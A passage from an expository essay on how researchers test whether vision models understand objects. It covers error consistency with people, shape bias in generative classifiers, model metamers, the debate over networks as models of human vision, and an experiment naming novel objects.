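In the invented example, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A model with the concept passes 60% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by 6. But this assumes that a model without the concept rarely passes by other means. If it did so half the time, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, and a pass would be very weak evidence.

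#### Different errors

One way to look for other means is to compare the mistakes. Two observers who recognise objects in the same way should tend to fail on the same images. Raw agreement doesn't show this well. If two observers are each right about 95% of the images, then they must agree on at least 90%, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong, even if they never make the same mistake. *Error consistency* corrects for chance:

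error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the images. If the observed agreement is 0.90, their error consistency is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05, so 90% agreement can be slightly worse than chance. A score of 1 would mean that both always fail on the same images.

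Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found that people's errors were much more consistent with one another than with the models' errors. On the 12 test sets where models beat people, the more accurate models' errors were no more like people's than the other models' were. On the other five (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, blurred images and cue-conflict images), the more accurate models made errors more like people's. So the models may have come closer to the human method on line drawings and blurred pictures while using a different method to beat people on noisy ones.

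Most of the models' errors were consistent with one another, even when their designs and training methods were very different. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models learned the same shortcuts from similar data. If so, changing the training data should affect the errors more than changing the design, and it did. Two copies of one network, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on stylised ones, agreed less in their errors than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs.

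If a classifier makes different errors from people, that is evidence that it uses a different method, but the method may still track the object. A colour-blind birdwatcher presumably confuses different birds than other birdwatchers do, but we would still say he understands birds. Error consistency measures how closely a classifier's errors match people's, so it is relevant to understanding only to the extent that understanding requires recognising objects the way people do.

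#### Classifiers that generate pictures

If shape bias were a good sign of understanding, some models from 2023 would have as much of it as people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used programs that create pictures from text to label pictures instead. Two of these programs, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To classify a picture, the software proceeds as follows:

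1. It adds random noise to the picture.
2. For each possible label, the model tries to restore the picture, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. The software measures how far each restored picture is from the original, averages over many rounds of noise, and chooses the label with the smallest distance.

In symbols, the answer is the label *y* that minimises the average of *w* · ‖*x* − *x̃*(noisy *x*, *y*)‖², where *x̃* is the restored picture and *w* is larger for rounds with little noise. The third program, Parti, calculates directly how probable the picture is given each description, without using noise.

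The table shows results on the same 17 sets of images, with CLIP and several ordinary classifiers for comparison. ViT-22B is a very large vision transformer. People have an average shape bias of 96%.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
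| CLIP, one description per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's shape bias is slightly higher than people's. Its errors are the most human-like in the table, but they still match people's errors far less than different people's errors match each other. Jaini and colleagues also gave programs like Imagen ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that people can see as a rabbit or a duck. The programs could restore the drawing as either animal, with the head facing the way people see it.

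The last three rows suggest that the high shape bias may partly reflect missing surface detail rather than an understanding of objects. Adding noise to a ResNet-50's pictures during training and testing raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, while its accuracy fell and its errors became less like people's. Noise hides fine surface detail more than it hides outlines, so the network relied on outlines because little else was left. Imagen may have a similar advantage, since it worked on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. But noise can't fully explain the high shape bias, because Parti reached 92% without it. The two rows for CLIP are another reason to be cautious about shape bias, since using more descriptions per label made the same network more accurate but lowered its shape bias by 23 points.

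These programs differ from ordinary classifiers in size, training data and much else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of learning to generate pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, which gradually shifted one kind of network from learning to tell classes apart towards learning what images look like. Shape bias rose steadily with the share of generative training, to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. In networks with a generative share of at least 30%, letting the network refine the picture before answering raised shape bias further, without retraining. Generative training therefore seems to increase the preference for shape, but, as with stylised training, this doesn't settle whether the network has learned what a cow is.

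#### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Passing a test shows only that a model does well on the images in that test. Another approach is to search for physically different images that the model processes as equivalent. *MAME*, a paper on methods for finding such images, calls them *metamers*. People have metamers too. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look exactly like pure yellow light.

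Every classifier has to ignore some differences, so having metamers is not a fault. The question is whether a model ignores the same differences as people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this for sight and hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* and concluded that models do not. Jacobsen and colleagues' hybrid pictures are an earlier example, in which an ox and a teapot can have identical label scores.

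Metamers can expose what an ordinary test misses because the search for them isn't limited to pictures somebody thought to include. Suppose a network correctly labels every cow in a test, whether on grass, sand or snow. If a picture that looks nothing like a cow produces the same internal activations as one of those cows, then something other than a cow is enough to produce the same label. But the objection about strange images applies fully here. Such a picture may be very different from anything the network would be given in use, and the network may still tell cows from horses in every real photograph.

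### The dispute over models of human vision

Psychologists and neuroscientists also dispute whether these networks are good models of human vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that they are not. Supporters point out that the networks label photographs more accurately than any other model and best predict people's errors and the brain's responses to pictures. Bowers and colleagues reply that these successes don't show why the predictions are good.

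Faces share a shape, but they also tend to share colour and texture. If a brain area responded to the shape of faces and a network responded to their texture, the network would still predict the brain area's responses well on a set of pictures that includes many faces. Only an experiment that varies shape and texture separately could reveal the difference.

Bowers and colleagues complain that popular benchmarks discard such information even when it exists. Brain-Score, which rates networks by their similarity to the primate visual system, includes the 2021 data from Geirhos and colleagues, who altered pictures in different ways to test specific ideas. But Brain-Score averages the results over all the alterations. Bowers and colleagues also claim that networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision.

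The article by Bowers and colleagues drew 29 published commentaries. Many supporters of the networks objected that it offered no better model. Schrimpf and his co-authors wrote that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, and that they avoid the public benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, describe networks as a language in which researchers can state theories. On that view, the failure of one network refutes only the theory it expresses. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly see networks as a general framework for modelling in psychology.

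Wichmann and colleagues take a middle position in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023). They agree that machine learning researchers tend to chase benchmark scores but want both prediction and explanation, since "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted". A longer review by Wichmann and Geirhos, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), calls networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

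In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks, but they reject the demand that every serious model of vision must work on photographs. An older model called JIM recognises only simple line drawings, but they say it explains people's sensitivity to how parts form a whole, which current networks don't. They also concede that networks have had some successes. They were surprised to replicate a 2016 finding by Kubilius and colleagues that networks share some of people's sensitivity to particular properties of shape.

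The two sides disagree widely about what counts as evidence. In one exchange, Sexton and Love replaced the activations in one layer of a network with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures, converted into a form the network could use. The network still labelled the pictures better than chance, which they took as a sign that brains and networks represent objects similarly. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in the other. They add that even a better result could come from shape information in the brain that happens to match texture information in the network.

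Bowers and colleagues seem right to favor controlled experiments over benchmark scores, and the history of the texture experiments supports them. Burgert and colleagues could question the texture account only because they damaged shape and texture separately, and they could not have done so from a single benchmark score. The broader claim made by Bowers and colleagues is harder to judge, since it depends on which psychological findings are counted and which networks are tested.

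The dispute is less about understanding than it may seem. A network could detect cows very well and still be a poor model of human vision, just as an aeroplane can fly without being a good model of a bird. Another network could recognise objects at a glance in the same way people do, yet contain no other information about them.

### Names for new objects

When a test uses familiar objects, it is difficult to rule out that the model saw similar pictures in training. Tür and colleagues avoid this problem by teaching vision-language models made-up names for objects, many of which had never existed before. They used an image generator to make 90 objects: 30 familiar ones, such as a chair; 30 that combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and 30 that were entirely new. They then gradually altered each object in 11 ways, with up to 20 steps. The changes included removing or adding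 parts, bending the shape, replacing the surface and shifting the colours.

In the main comparison, a model saw the original object with its new name, then an altered version. It rated its agreement that both could have that name on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs of pictures, and three people rated each pair. The five models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

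People and models largely agreed about which changes matter. Both lowered their ratings most when the object gained or lost parts, and next most when its shape changed. Shifting the colours had almost no effect on most models' ratings. The correlation between people's and models' ratings across types of change ranged from about 0.69 for the weakest model to above 0.9 for GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that the models give structure more weight than surface for objects they can't have memorised.

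But the models' ratings for the name stayed much higher than people's. Halfway through the series, when an object had lost many parts or much of its shape, people's ratings averaged below 3, meaning they disagreed that the name still applied, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the end of the series, people also rated new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings varied little between kinds of objects.

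It is not clear that the models were wrong. No rule sets how many parts a new object can lose before its name stops applying, so people and models may draw the line in different places. Tür and colleagues also ran a test with a clearer answer, in which they showed Qwen2-VL pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same new name. It most often answered 3, which is mild disagreement, but in 30% of cases it answered 6. That suggests a general tendency to agree, which may also have raised its ratings in the main experiment. They did not run this test on the other four models.

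Tür and colleagues also checked 100 of the more complex picture edits by hand and found flaws in 18 of them. The five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a larger model's category boundaries might well be closer to people's.

The experiment mostly concerns the claim that a system that tracks an object will change its answer when the object changes. The models do move towards a new answer, and for roughly the right reasons, but more slowly than people do. Recording only whether each model finally rejected the name would miss how similar its ranking of the changes was to people's.

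### Accounts of understanding

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. On one account, it is *reliable tracking*, so to understand cows is to respond to signs that accompany cows across a wide enough range of conditions. The first premise is then true by definition, and the tests directly measure understanding under the conditions they cover. But this account seems too generous, because an automatic door tracks approaching people very reliably and hardly anyone would say that it understands them.

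A definition of understanding that requires *use across tasks* excludes the door. Under this definition, someone who understands cows can use the same knowledge to recognise a cow, draw one, count its legs, and judge whether a strange animal is one. A classifier can show little of this, because it can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Its failures still count against it, but even a perfect score would be evidence about only one task.

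Models that can do several tasks provide a better test, and their results so far are mixed. Jaini and colleagues found that all three of their generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. The same models also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. The matching weakness suggests that recognising and drawing depend on shared knowledge, as this account requires, but that the knowledge is incomplete. In the counting tests, by contrast, models that could evidently recognise a dog misreported how many legs it had, so their ability in one task didn't carry over to another.

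A third account holds that understanding involves a conscious grasp of the thing, an experience of seeing what it is. Buckner mentions that many philosophers similarly regard a satisfying feeling of understanding as the goal of scientific explanation. No score on these tests could establish that a network has such an experience. A failure could count against it, but only if a conscious grasp of cows always brings the ability to track them. The first premise asserts this, but a defender of this account would still have to show it.

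Bowers and colleagues cite research in which people correctly classified objects while denying that they had seen them. If people can classify objects correctly without being aware of them, then correct classification is weak evidence of conscious understanding, in a person or a network.
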